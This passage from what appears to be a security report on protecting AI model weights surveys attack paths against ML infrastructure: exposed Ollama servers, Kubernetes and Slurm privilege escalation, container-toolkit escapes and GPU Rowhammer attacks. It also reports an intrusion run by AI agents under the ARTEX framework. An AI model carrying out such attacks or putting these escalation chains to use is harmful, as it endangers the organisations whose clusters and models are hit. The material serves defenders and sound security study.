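|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Just over 1,100 | September 2025 | Talos, quick Shodan search, reported by TechRadar |
| Ollama | 21,100; 10,600 without likely decoys; 1,500 that answered a question | September 2025 | Censys, one day, all ports |
| Ollama | 175,108; about 23,000 seen over 100 times | 293 days, published January 2026 | SentinelOne and Censys, every host seen |
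| Ollama | 12,269 | February 2026 | LeakIX, continuous scan for servers without a login |
| Ollama | About 25,000 | April 2026 | One researcher's scan |
| Ollama | Roughly 300,000 | May 2026 | Cyera's estimate, reported by NewMaxx |
| Ollama | 7,675, of which 4,209 showed signs of strangers | November 10, 2026 | Rapid7, model lists only, reported by Cornelißen |
| Ray | More than 230,000, including decoys | November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz, with charts from Shodan |
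| 44 AI products | 267,915 | July 2026 | Censys, reported by Pogorelec |
| AI endpoints of all kinds | 36,769, of which 2% had an HTTP login | September 2026 | Mysterium VPN, reported by Paganini |

The table has no row for Jupyter or MLflow because neither Pogorelec nor Sabin gives separate counts for them within Censys' total. A count of Jupyter servers would be especially easy to misread because Jupyter requires a token by default, so the number of servers that respond to a scan could be many times the number that allow access without credentials. Some notebooks are also left open on purpose, such as those for a class that run in disposable containers with nothing valuable in them. MLflow has no login by default, so a larger share of the servers in an MLflow count would probably be open.

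The Ollama counts since the Talos search all found thousands of servers that strangers could reach, though the program accepts only local connections unless someone changes a setting. Many of these servers are probably out of date. In a sample of 4,400 exposed servers, Malware Patrol found only about 7% running the latest stable version.

### What a scan can't see

A cluster behind a firewall does not appear in any of these counts, even if every laptop in the company can submit jobs to it. The counts also don't reflect cluster size. A Ray cluster has one dashboard however many workers it has, so a cluster of several hundred GPU machines would count the same as one running on a single desktop.

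Scans show little about what the models are worth. SentinelOne found mostly copies of three public families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, usually quantized to 4 bits. In Censys' data, about 87% of running models were smaller than 10 GB and only about 0.35% were larger than 100 GB. Most of the models found are presumably ones that anyone can download. But a company's private version of Llama is the same size as the public one and may have the same name, so names and sizes don't show which servers hold something valuable. A name can also overstate a model's value. Rapid7 found entries called gpt-4o, gpt-4 or claude-3-opus on 1,190 servers, and these are probably renamed small models.

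Rapid7's scan shows more about intruders than the others do because its researchers looked for traces intruders had left. According to Cornelißen, 3,091 servers listed models with marker names, some of which included the server's own address. When a server loads a model from an intruder's address, the intruder learns that the server accepts commands and can make outbound connections, which researchers can't test by only reading model lists. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the servers' owners had either not noticed them or not cared.

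On 55 servers, the names contained encoded paths to password files, environment variables or Amazon settings. These names show what someone was trying to get, but not whether the attempt worked. A list without such names doesn't prove that nobody tried, since an intruder can delete the entries.

About 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed in, a stranger could run up usage on the owner's account. Rapid7 doesn't know how many owners had signed in, because it sent no requests to the models.

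Scans are least informative about the companies with the most valuable weights. A frontier developer's training cluster should have no public address, so a scan could find only machines exposed by mistake, and it might not identify their owner. SentinelOne could not classify the network type of 16% to 19% of its hosts, depending on the method. The address of a rented machine usually identifies only the cloud provider, so if an employee of a leading lab left a test server open in a rented Amazon cloud account, it would probably be counted only as an Amazon host.

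## Kubernetes and Slurm as GPU schedulers

A cluster behind a firewall doesn't show up in scans, so an intruder usually gets in with a stolen credential or through a program left exposed. How far they get then depends largely on the scheduler. Kubernetes and Slurm both check who is submitting a job, which Ray didn't do until recently. Kubernetes gives programs identities, and administrators decide what each one may do. Slurm relies on users' Linux accounts and usually on one secret key that every node holds.

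### Pods, service accounts and the API server

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network address and run on the same node. To start a pod, a user or program sends a request to the API server, the cluster's job-submission interface. The API server checks the caller's identity and permissions, the scheduler picks a node with enough free GPUs, and the kubelet, an agent on that node, starts the containers.

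Microsoft's *Threat matrix for Kubernetes* points out that an intruder who exploits a flaw in a web application can use its pod's service account token to send requests to the API server. Role-based access control (RBAC) limits each account to a list of allowed actions. If RBAC is off, every token has unlimited rights. With RBAC on, a new service account can do almost nothing, so the danger comes from rights added later.

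Kubernetes administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, often one per team. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can attach any of its service accounts or stored secrets to a new pod and read them from inside. They may also be able to create a privileged pod, which has nearly the same powers as the node itself, or a pod that mounts the node's disk. Kubernetes can refuse such pods, but an administrator has to turn on that rule for each namespace or for the whole cluster.

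### Why training add-ons hold wide rights

Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a training run, so AI teams install add-ons that do. When a researcher requests a Ray cluster with eight GPU workers, for example, the KubeRay add-on creates the head pod, the worker pods and their network addresses. To do this for every team, KubeRay needs permission to create pods in every team's namespace, so a stolen KubeRay token gives an attacker far more access than a researcher's token would. In the first ShadowRay campaign, Oligo found a cluster where KubeRay had administrator rights over the whole cluster, which is more than it needs.

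KubeRay can also create pods for users who lack permission to create them directly. A researcher who may request a Ray cluster can describe the pods she wants in the request, and KubeRay creates them with its own permissions. Rules that reject privileged pods still apply to these pods, so they are a better safeguard than restricting who may create pods. Administrators can also limit KubeRay to chosen namespaces.

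NVIDIA's GPU Operator runs privileged pods on each GPU node to install what containers need to use the GPUs: a driver, a container runtime that can pass the GPU through, and a plugin that reports the number of free GPUs to Kubernetes. A cluster that bans privileged pods must therefore exempt the operator's namespace, and anyone who can create pods there is effectively an administrator of the GPU nodes. Putting the drivers in the nodes' disk image removes part of the need for privileged pods.

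Kubeflow, a collection of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes, was an early target. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) describes a campaign that put the XMRig cryptocurrency miner on tens of clusters that April. By default, Kubeflow's dashboard was reachable only from inside the cluster, so users had to open a tunnel through the API server to see it. Some users, apparently for convenience, changed a setting that exposed the dashboard to the internet, where anyone who found it could start containers.

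The attackers had at least two ways to deploy their container. Kubeflow lets a user choose the container image for a new notebook server, and nothing requires the image to contain a notebook. An attacker could also open an ordinary notebook and use its service account, which by default could deploy more containers in its namespace. According to Microsoft, the attackers used a service account in this way. The fix was to close the dashboard to outsiders, require a login and allow only trusted images.

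In June 2021, *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) reported another campaign against Kubeflow. Both campaigns aimed to mine cryptocurrency, and Microsoft's 2020 report describes no theft of models or data. But a notebook that can start containers may also be able to mount its team's datasets and checkpoints in them.

### From one stolen token to the whole cluster

In *Agentic Attacks*, a Wiz article, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) describe an intrusion that went much further, and link it to a campaign that tried to break into more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November 2026. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out attacks, or a tool derived from it. The agents tried stolen cloud keys, sign-up pages and open storage at many companies in parallel, and sent almost every request from a different home or office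 internet address.

At one company, stolen credentials for its code-hosting service gave the attacker access to private repositories. The attacker then made the company's automatic build system hand over cloud access and the secrets it held. In parallel, they took over the company's Kubernetes cluster:

1. They obtained the service-account token of an application pod. McCarthy and Ramati don't explain how.
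2. The account had the right to create privileged pods with the node's disk mounted, so the attacker created one.
3. From that pod they copied the node's own certificates and the service-account token of every pod on the node. The kubelet has to keep these tokens on the node so that it can give them to the pods.
4. One token belonged to cert-manager, an add-on that issues certificates for encrypted connections. It could read the secrets of Argo CD, a program that installs software on the cluster.
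5. Those secrets led to the role of cluster administrator.

The attacker only had to reach a node where one of the two add-ons kept a token, and did not need a flaw in either. Cert-manager stores certificates and their private keys as Kubernetes secrets, so a standard installation can read secrets in every namespace. Argo CD commonly has administrator rights because it has to install anything a team asks for.

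McCarthy and Ramati don't say whether the cluster had GPUs, but no step of the attack depends on them. A GPU cluster running the same add-ons would be vulnerable to the same attack, and its nodes would also hold the tokens of any training add-ons running there. A cluster administrator can read every stored secret, including storage keys, and can start a pod on any node and mount the checkpoint folder in it.

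The most important mistake was granting the right to create privileged pods, which an application almost never needs. Administrators often keep important add-ons on separate nodes, which helps against an intruder who breaks out of a container, and GPU drivers add to the risk of such a breakout. Separate nodes wouldn't have helped much here, because someone who can create privileged pods can usually also choose which node they run on.

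The attacker made little effort to hide. The AI agents labelled their pods and workspaces as penetration tests, and Wiz's sensor flagged the privileged pod. On a GPU cluster, new privileged pods outside the GPU Operator's namespace and a few other system namespaces should be rare enough that someone can look at each one.

### Slurm and its shared key

Slurm comes from supercomputing, where hundreds of researchers share one machine. They connect to a login node over SSH and submit jobs there. A controller, slurmctld, keeps the queue and assigns nodes. Each compute node runs a daemon, slurmd, which waits for work, starts it and reports back. SchedMD, the NVIDIA-owned company that developed Slurm, compares slurmd to a remote shell. The daemon normally runs as root, the Linux administrator account, because it has to start processes under any user's account.

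The controller therefore has to verify who sent each request. Most sites use MUNGE, a program that runs on every machine in the cluster. When a researcher submits a job, her command gets a credential from the local MUNGE daemon. The daemon gets her user ID from the operating system, puts it in a short message with the time, and seals the message with a secret key. The controller's copy of MUNGE has the same key, so it can check the seal and pass the sender's user ID to Slurm.

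According to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, the MUNGE key must be on the controller, the compute nodes and every machine from which users submit jobs. Only the MUNGE account should be able to read the file, but root can read any file. An intruder who becomes root on one node can copy the key and forge credentials for any user. They can then submit jobs as the user who owns the flagship model and read its checkpoints. Unless the site has blocked jobs by root, they can probably run code as root on the other nodes too.

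Attackers with root on one node may not need to compromise Slurm, because they can often read every user's files on the shared storage, as with traditional NFS. Some file systems, however, limit what root may do from a compute node. In *High-Performance Computing Security*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) warn that root on one compute node may be equivalent to root on all of them, depending on the configuration.

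MUNGE's design assumes that every node can be trusted. This made some sense when one team ran a machine in a locked room, and it keeps the check fast. It is a poor fit for a cluster where outsiders' code runs on every node and the login node, which also holds the key, faces the internet. Slurm's own authentication method, available since version 23.11, also relies on one key shared by all hosts. Recovery is easier with this method because, from version 24.05, it accepts several keys at once, so administrators can replace one without restarting everything together.

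Slurm also has an optional web service, slurmrestd, which lets programs submit jobs without logging in to a login node. Callers can authenticate with a signed token that names the user. The controller accepts the token for both job submissions and queries, but the compute daemons reject it, according to SchedMD's *JWT token questions* (2021). The job then runs with all the user's rights, according to SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*. Anyone who steals a token can therefore act as that user until the token expires. The signing key belongs on the controller and the accounting server, so taking over a compute node doesn't expose it, though it does expose the MUNGE key.

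### Flaws in MUNGE and Slurm

In February 2026, Chris Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, announced a flaw that might let a user without root get the key (Dunlap (2026), in *CVE-2026-25506*). Someone with an ordinary account on a node could send the daemon a message that declared an address longer than MUNGE expected. MUNGE didn't check the length, so the message could make the daemon leak key material from its memory. Every version from 0.5 to 0.5.17 had the flaw, and 0.5.18 fixed it. Titouan Lazard of the security company LEXFO found it in an audit, and Dunlap had no indication that attackers had used it.

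Tim Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, told sites to treat the flaw as if it gave any local user root access. Dunlap wanted sites to schedule a maintenance window and generate a new key. Wickberg advised against this for sites that updated promptly, because the key can't be changed safely while the cluster is running. But updating doesn't help if someone has already copied the key, and the flaw was present in every release since 0.5. A site with valuable models has good reason to follow Dunlap's advice and change the key the next time the queue is empty.

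Most of the serious flaws in Slurm itself have also needed an account on the cluster:

| Flaw | Made public | Who could use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-41914 | October 2023 | Any user | Take over or delete other people's files |
| CVE-2023-49938 | December 2023 | Any user | Open files with the rights of groups the user doesn't belong to |
| CVE-2025-43904 | May 2025 | A coordinator, who manages one group's users | Make a user an administrator |
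| CVE-2026-65107 | September 2026 | Any user | Write a file to a forbidden location |
| CVE-2026-65140 | September 2026 | An operator, one rank below administrator | Alter administrators' accounts |

The two group flaws were nearly the same mistake. Slurm's sbcast feature copies a file to all the nodes of a job. It relies on a list of the user's groups, which a user could alter in 2023. Debian's *CVE-2026-65107* describes a user doing so again in 2026. This time, according to Wickberg's announcement of the September 2026 fixes, Slurm skipped the credential check for the program libraries that sbcast can send along with a file. AI teams often use group rights to protect a shared checkpoint folder, and anyone who can write to a folder of pickle checkpoints can run code as a member of the team.

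Slurm also had two flaws involving user privileges. Wickberg (2025) attributed the first to a mistake in how the accounting system handled coordinators' permissions. At a university, a coordinator might be whoever looks after a laboratory's accounts, so a fairly ordinary staff member could have exploited it. The second, from 2026, let an operator change administrators' accounts through the same system's database. Neither announcement mentions an attack.

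SchedMD told its paying customers about these flaws at least two weeks before it told the public. Sites that install Slurm from a Linux distribution may wait longer for fixes. Debian fixed CVE-2026-65107 in its 2025 release, but its tracker still listed the package in the 2023 release as vulnerable. Ubuntu's *USN-8236-1* covers the 2023 group flaw and the 2025 coordinator flaw, but the fixed packages come through Ubuntu's extended security service. Administrators who run only ordinary updates on machines not enrolled in that service could miss them.

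### The supercomputer intrusions of May 2020

The best-known attack on this kind of cluster did not exploit a flaw in Slurm. In May 2020, supercomputer centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland cut off outside access after finding intruders. ARCHER, the UK's national research supercomputer in Edinburgh, closed on May 11 and required users to replace their passwords and SSH keys. The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, reported that the attackers were moving from site to site with stolen SSH credentials. The security company Cado concluded that the attackers had probably used a known Linux kernel flaw to gain root access, and that they had then installed a miner for the cryptocurrency Monero.

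An intruder who steals keys at one scientific computing centre can often use them to get into others. A scientist may have accounts at several centres and keep a private key at one of them to log in to the next. Users' home folders sit on shared storage, so an intruder with root on a single login node may be able to read the keys of thousands of people. Many of these keys have no password because users' scripts have to use them unattended. The intruder's login at the next centre then looks like a known scientist logging in from a known university.

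EGI described some of the attacks as having no known purpose, so mining may not have been the only aim. AI developers have largely copied the setup that failed: a login node on the internet, accessed with SSH keys, with one shared file system and Slurm behind it. A second factor at login, such as a code from a phone, would have stopped an intruder who had only the key, but it doesn't stop one who already has root on the login node and takes over a user's open session.

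### What users can see and reach

Ordinary users who do nothing clever get rather different access under the two schedulers:

| | Kubernetes | Slurm |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a job runs as | A service account, plus a Linux user that the pod's author can often choose | The Linux account of the person who submitted it |
| What separates users | Namespaces, roles and pod rules, all set up by administrators | Linux accounts and file permissions |
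| Network between jobs | Open between all pods until someone adds rules | Slurm adds no rules |
| Other people's jobs | Hidden unless a role allows it | Visible to everyone unless the site hides them |
| What root on one node gives | Tokens of the pods there and the node's own identity | A key that can impersonate any user |

Slurm separates users better by default because the operating system enforces their Linux accounts. Kubernetes pods often run as root inside their container, or under whatever user ID (UID) the pod's author specified. If a pod mounts a shared folder that trusts UIDs, as traditional NFS does, a researcher can give the pod a colleague's UID and open the colleague's files. To prevent this, the administrator has to restrict which UIDs each namespace may use.

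Slurm shows users more about each other's work than Kubernetes does. By default, "all information is visible to all users," according to documentation quoted in DelVento's *enabling job script archival* (2023). A user can list who is running what, under what name and on how many nodes, which would show someone planning to steal a model which account trains the largest one. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* recommends a setting that hides other people's accounts, usage and jobs, and a feature that gives each job its own temporary folders on a shared node. Guo and colleagues point out that users on login nodes can often also see the commands that others type. A tracker token typed as part of a command is then visible to anyone who lists the running programs.

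In Kubernetes, users see only what their roles allow, but teams that share a namespace can usually see each other's pods in full, including any keys set as environment variables in the pod spec. On older clusters, anyone who could connect to a node's kubelet could also list that node's pods without logging in.

The network is a weak point in both Kubernetes and Slurm. A Kubernetes pod can connect to every other pod in the cluster unless an administrator writes network policies, and some network plugins don't enforce those policies. Slurm leaves network restrictions to the site, so a job can usually connect to any service that another user's job has started. If a researcher starts an older version of Ray inside her Slurm job, every other user of the cluster may be able to run code under her account. The site's firewall doesn't prevent this, because those users are already inside it.

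### NIST's guidance

Guo and colleagues divide a supercomputer into four zones, each with its own rules, for login nodes, management servers, compute nodes and storage. They also recommend separate physical networks, such as one for administrators and a fast one that joins the compute nodes to the storage. The scheduler belongs in the management zone, and only machines inside the cluster should be able to reach it. Slurm sites generally work this way. Kubernetes services from the large cloud companies often give the API server a public address unless the customer asks for a private one. A publicly reachable API server relies mainly on its login and permission checks for protection.

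*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft follow-up document, turns the zones into rules for operators. Under the draft, users should reach only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. Only administrators may log in to management and storage servers, and they should use a different network path from ordinary users. Everyone needs a second factor to enter the cluster, but a user may then move between nodes without one, as long as the identity stays the same.

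These rules would have limited the 2020 intrusions mainly at the point of entry. An intruder with root on a node can easily use the shared MUNGE key to impersonate other users, without being asked for a second factor. The draft also acknowledges that encrypting traffic inside the cluster may not yet be practical, and suggests using private networks that outsiders can't route to instead.

Some of the advice fits AI companies less well than research centres. The draft ranks compute nodes and storage servers last for logging, to save performance and storage, but the ShadowRay attackers did much of their work on compute nodes. Guo and colleagues also note that centres often put their data-transfer nodes outside the usual firewall, because inspecting the traffic would slow it down. These nodes can reach the checkpoint storage and have a very fast outside connection, so a limit on outgoing traffic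 has to cover them to be of any use against weight theft.

Their advice on GPUs applies to both kinds of site. When a job ends, its data can remain in the node's memory and in the GPU, so they recommend resetting the GPU and rebooting or checking the node before the next user's job starts. This uses computing time, which may be why the draft requires only clearing the GPU. NIST published the final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) in May. It adapts 60 of NIST's standard security controls to supercomputers, and one of its stated purposes is to protect AI models.

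## GPU drivers and container isolation

Training and serving jobs often run in containers. To use an NVIDIA GPU, a program needs device files, plus libraries that match the driver in the host's kernel. The builder of a container image can't know which driver version the host will have, so software on the host adds the matching files each time a container starts. That software runs with host privileges and handles files that the image's builder chose.

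### How a container gets its GPU

The host software is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. According to Wiz, Docker normally passes a description of the container to a program called runc, which gives the container its own view of files, processes and the network, then starts the user's program inside it. The toolkit runs before runc and adds a hook, a helper program that runc has to call partway through setup. The hook mounts the device files and driver libraries in the container, where they appear like any other files. Runc then applies the remaining restrictions and starts the user's program.

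The hook runs as a privileged process on the host before some of the container's restrictions take effect. If anything in the image can influence what the hook does, the image's author can act on the host.

The GPU driver is a second large piece of privileged code. It runs in the host's kernel and handles requests from every GPU container on the machine. In May 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a driver flaw, CVE-2026-24187, in which the driver kept using memory it had already released. The flaw scores 8.8 out of 10 for severity, but an attacker needs local access to exploit it. In a forum post, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company with GPUs in a financial customer's closed network asked whether it had to install the patch. Operators of clusters that run other people's code probably should install it, because every job has local access.

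### What the toolkit took from the image

Some images carry newer versions of NVIDIA's libraries, so that a program can run on a machine with an older driver. The toolkit looked for these in a folder inside the image, checked that each path stayed within the container, and then mounted the files one by one. Wiz found that an attacker could build an image in which a path led somewhere else after the check, and the toolkit would then mount the host's whole disk in the container (CVE-2024-0132).

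The container could only read the host's disk, but that was enough to copy any checkpoint or credential stored there. Wiz then took full control of the host by using the container to contact Docker's control interface and start a privileged container. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.16.1, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024).

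NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but NVIDIA's own security team and others noticed that the check could still be bypassed. *CVE-2025-23359* (Yupeng, 2025), a notice from a Huawei address, reported that the bypass worked on every version from 1.0.0 to 1.17.3. The security company Trend Micro also found the fix incomplete (The Hacker News, 2025). Version 1.17.4 closed the gap by no longer mounting the image's own libraries unless an operator enables this.

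The next serious flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was in a hook that handled the same compatibility libraries. Wiz researchers reported it to NVIDIA through the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025 and describe it in *NVIDIAScape*. The hook inherited its environment variables from the container image, and on Linux an environment variable can make a program load extra code when it starts. An image could therefore make the privileged hook load code from the image itself. The researchers got root on the host with a three-line build file. Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw, and operators who couldn't upgrade could turn the hook off.

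Versions before 1.17.5 had this flaw only in a mode based on the Container Device Interface, a standard way of describing devices to container software. That mode avoided the 2024 flaw because it skipped the faulty code, so an operator who had switched to it for safety may have been exposed to the new one.

| Flaw | What the toolkit relied on | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A path leading to the same place after the check | Up to 1.16.1 |
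| CVE-2024-0134 | Links made during start-up staying inside the container | Before 1.17.0 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The same as CVE-2024-0132, after an incomplete fix | Up to 1.17.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Environment variables set by the image | Up to 1.17.7 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Something it had checked earlier staying the same | Up to 1.19.0 |

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe the second of these only briefly. Two more flaws from January 2025 could also be exploited with a crafted image. One let the image change a program on the host (Tenable's *CVE-2024-0135* (2025)), and the other gave it access to the host's devices, but only in a non-default configuration (Tenable's *CVE-2024-0136* (2025)).

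The 2026 flaw is another time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives it a score of 8.5 and lists no workaround other than updating to 1.19.1. Amazon patched its Linux distribution on July 20 (AWS, *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297*, 2026). In November, however, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260*, a page that collects vulnerability records, still listed no fixed version and advised users to wait for one. An administrator who relied on that page could have left the flaw unpatched for months.

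Patching one check at a time will probably leave more of these flaws. NVIDIA has also reduced what a subverted hook can do. It moved one hook into isolated namespaces, which expose less of the host to it (NVIDIA's *Release Notes*). In one of the toolkit's modes, operators can now turn off individual hooks they don't need (NVIDIA).

There is no public evidence that criminals have used any of these flaws. CISA, which adds an assessment of exploitation to many CVE records, entered "none" for NVIDIAScape in July 2025 (MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*) and for the 2026 flaw a year later (OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026)). For the bypass of the first fix, it recorded only a proof of concept (MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359*). CISA made these assessments within days or weeks of publication, so they are weak evidence about later use. Decoy servers wouldn't help much in detecting it either, since the attack arrives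 in an image and needs a machine with a GPU and the toolkit. Still, the intruders in the published cases had easier ways out of a container, such as a service account that could create privileged pods.

### Clouds with many customers on one machine

These flaws matter most to companies that run customers' containers on shared GPU machines, because the attack requires only a container image, which the customer supplies. From the host, a malicious customer could read or change the models and data of everyone else on the machine. Wiz found that CVE-2024-0132 worked at several cloud providers, and at some of them it could have led to control of a Kubernetes cluster that several customers shared. This was research on the providers' real services, which Wiz had permission to publish only after the fixes.

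gVisor, Google's tool for isolating containers more strictly, didn't stop the attack. It puts a layer of its own between a container and the host's kernel, but it supports the NVIDIA toolkit, and the toolkit still mounted host files in the container. The step from there to full control failed on some versions of Linux without changes.

Wiz recommends that providers separate customers with at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and can have its own GPU driver and toolkit, so a customer who escapes from a container gets control of a machine that holds only that customer's work. But a provider that gives each customer a virtual machine with a whole GPU can't sell the GPU's idle time to others.

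A company that runs only its own jobs faces less risk from other tenants, but it still runs container images built by outsiders. An attacker could exploit NVIDIAScape without an exposed service by tampering with an image in a registry the company uses or persuading a developer to try a malicious one. Root on a GPU node then gives the attacker access to other jobs' tokens or to Slurm's shared key.

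### Ways of sharing a card

Kubernetes normally assigns whole GPUs, so a job that requests one has it to itself until the job ends. This gives the best separation while the job runs, but it can leave the GPU mostly idle, for example when a notebook's user is away.

With time slicing, several programs take turns on one card. NVIDIA's GPU Operator can set this up, with slices of 250 milliseconds by default (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025, *GPUHammer*). Programs keep their data in the card's memory between turns. Software such as Google's Kubernetes service can stop one user's program from reading another's data, but the data still lies side by side in the same memory chips. If the card crashes, everyone's work can stop too.

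Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available on some NVIDIA data-centre cards, splits a card into partitions. Each partition has its own memory channels, the paths between the processor and the memory chips, so data from users on different partitions are never in the same bank, or block of memory rows. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode goes further by assigning one or more whole cards to a single protected virtual machine.

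MIG and time slicing divide a GPU among users, but neither stops an attacker who escapes through the container toolkit to a shared host. Anyone with root on that host controls the driver for the whole GPU.

### Reading leftovers from GPU memory

A GPU can leak data when it doesn't clear memory between programs. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested this for local memory, a small, fast area in the GPU where programs keep intermediate results. One program repeatedly wrote known values there. Another, running as a separate process, read local memory without writing to it first. On vulnerable GPUs, it got the first program's values.

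The researchers then used the flaw to eavesdrop on another user's conversation with a language model. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, they recovered about 5.5 MB each time the GPU started a task, or about 181 MB per question to a 7-billion-parameter model, which was enough to reconstruct the answer closely. The attack doesn't directly copy the weights, which are in the card's much larger main memory.

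LeftoverLocals affected Apple, Qualcomm and AMD GPUs. The NVIDIA cards the researchers tested were not vulnerable, though earlier academic work had found leaks between processes on NVIDIA cards, including through local memory. Apple and Qualcomm fixed some of their products. AMD offered a mode that clears local memory between processes, but an administrator has to turn it on, so the setting is worth checking on clusters where users share AMD GPUs. No public report describes an attacker using LeftoverLocals outside a laboratory.

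### Changing bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in rows packed closely together. When a program activates one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Researchers had long exploited this effect, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computers before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed it on a discrete graphics card in 2025.

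GPUHammer reports a Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. The memory's built-in defense could track only 16 frequently activated rows per bank, so the researchers activated more than that. They got eight bit flips across the four banks they tested. They got none on an A100, a data-centre card with a different kind of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

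An attacker who shares a time-sliced GPU with the victim can arrange for the victim's model weights to land on a memory bit that is prone to flipping. If the weights are 16-bit numbers and the flip turns the top exponent bit from 0 to 1, the affected weight becomes 65,536 times larger. One such flip cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to 0.08%. The attacker had to try different positions, but eight attempts were usually enough.

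The attack required error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the card repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. ECC is optional on the A6000, where it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. In July 2025 NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

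Three attacks in 2026, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data lies in memory. By changing an entry, a program could read and write other programs' GPU memory and then take over the host. An attacker could therefore, in principle, steal another program's model weights as well as damage them, though error-correcting memory (ECC) stopped all three attacks.

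Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then defeated ECC. Earlier attacks had spent as many accesses on decoy rows as on the rows next to the target, partly because GPUs merge repeated requests for the same data. The new method avoids the merging and activates the important rows up to 6.6 times as often. On the same model of card, with ECC off, the number of flips rose enormously:

| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | What the researchers did with them |
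|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined models' accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Took over the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took over the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Took over the host, with ECC on |

With so many bit flips, some memory blocks have two or three at once. Two make the card report an error and stop, which happened about once an hour on the A6000 with ECC on. Three can make ECC "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. The researchers found one such error that let them take over the host even with ECC on and the IOMMU enabled, which is host hardware that limits the parts of host memory a device may access. They also exploited detected errors, because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped, but that method needed the IOMMU off.

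The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover with ECC on for all four vulnerable cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but the GPUThor paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. The researchers rented the other three from a cloud provider that kept ECC off and didn't let customers turn it on, which made those cards easier to attack.

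NVIDIA published new advice in August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network that shares computing among research institutions, operators should turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares cards. ECC isn't a complete defense by itself, and a driver update can't fully fix a hardware problem. MIG or whole-card assignment prevents bit flips in another customer's data, but a customer with a whole card can still attack the host. The A6000 takeover with ECC on assumed the attacker had a whole card.

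GPUThor reports no bit flips on the other cards it tested, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30. None of the published attacks works on cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind normally used to train large models. GPUThor warns that a triple flip could get past the ECC on an A100 too, but no one has yet produced one on that card.

Enoch Root (2026), in Kaspersky's *GPUThor*, calls Rowhammer attacks on GPUs largely theoretical, and no public report describes one in a real intrusion. On the A6000 with ECC on, finding usable bit flips took about four days of hammering, and the takeover then took under two minutes. An intruder who can already run code on a GPU node can read the job's storage keys in seconds.

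## Unauthenticated traffic between training and inference workers

An attacker may need only access to the same network to attack the traffic between nodes, because workers generally accept messages from any machine that can connect to them. That access could come from a notebook pod, a login node or another team's server. Attacks through a GPU or its driver, by contrast, require running code on the victim's node.

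### How a distributed PyTorch job starts

When a scheduler starts a PyTorch job on several machines, the workers don't know how to reach one another. One worker, usually the first, opens a TCPStore, a table of names and values that the others can read and write over an ordinary network connection. The launcher gives each worker the store's address, the worker's number in the job and the number of workers to expect.

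The workers then use the store to find each other. With Gloo, a library that mainly moves data between CPUs, each worker writes its network address there, and the workers connect directly. With NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs, one worker writes its address and a random number to the store. The others contact that worker, learn who is in the group and set up faster connections.

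In the simplest kind of multi-GPU training, every GPU holds a full copy of the weights and works on different text, so the GPUs must add up their gradients after each batch. Lee, Wang and colleagues describe the usual method, ring all-reduce, in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). With three GPUs, each splits its gradients into three chunks and passes one to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After two steps, each GPU holds the finished total for one chunk. They pass these totals around in two more steps, so that every GPU has all three.

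PyTorch adds no login to any of this. According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, the distributed features are "intended for internal communication only" and run the work they receive "without performing any checks". What protection exists comes from the libraries and hardware underneath:

| Step | Login | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Workers meet at the store | None | None |
| NCCL workers find one another | A random number, which anyone can read in the store | None |
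| Gradients through Gloo | None by default; certificates in an optional mode | None by default; TLS in the optional mode |
| Gradients through NCCL inside one machine | None | Only if the GPUs run in confidential computing mode |
| Gradients through NCCL between machines | Connection numbers and memory keys, if the network uses RDMA | None unless the network adds it |
| Remote function calls | None | None |

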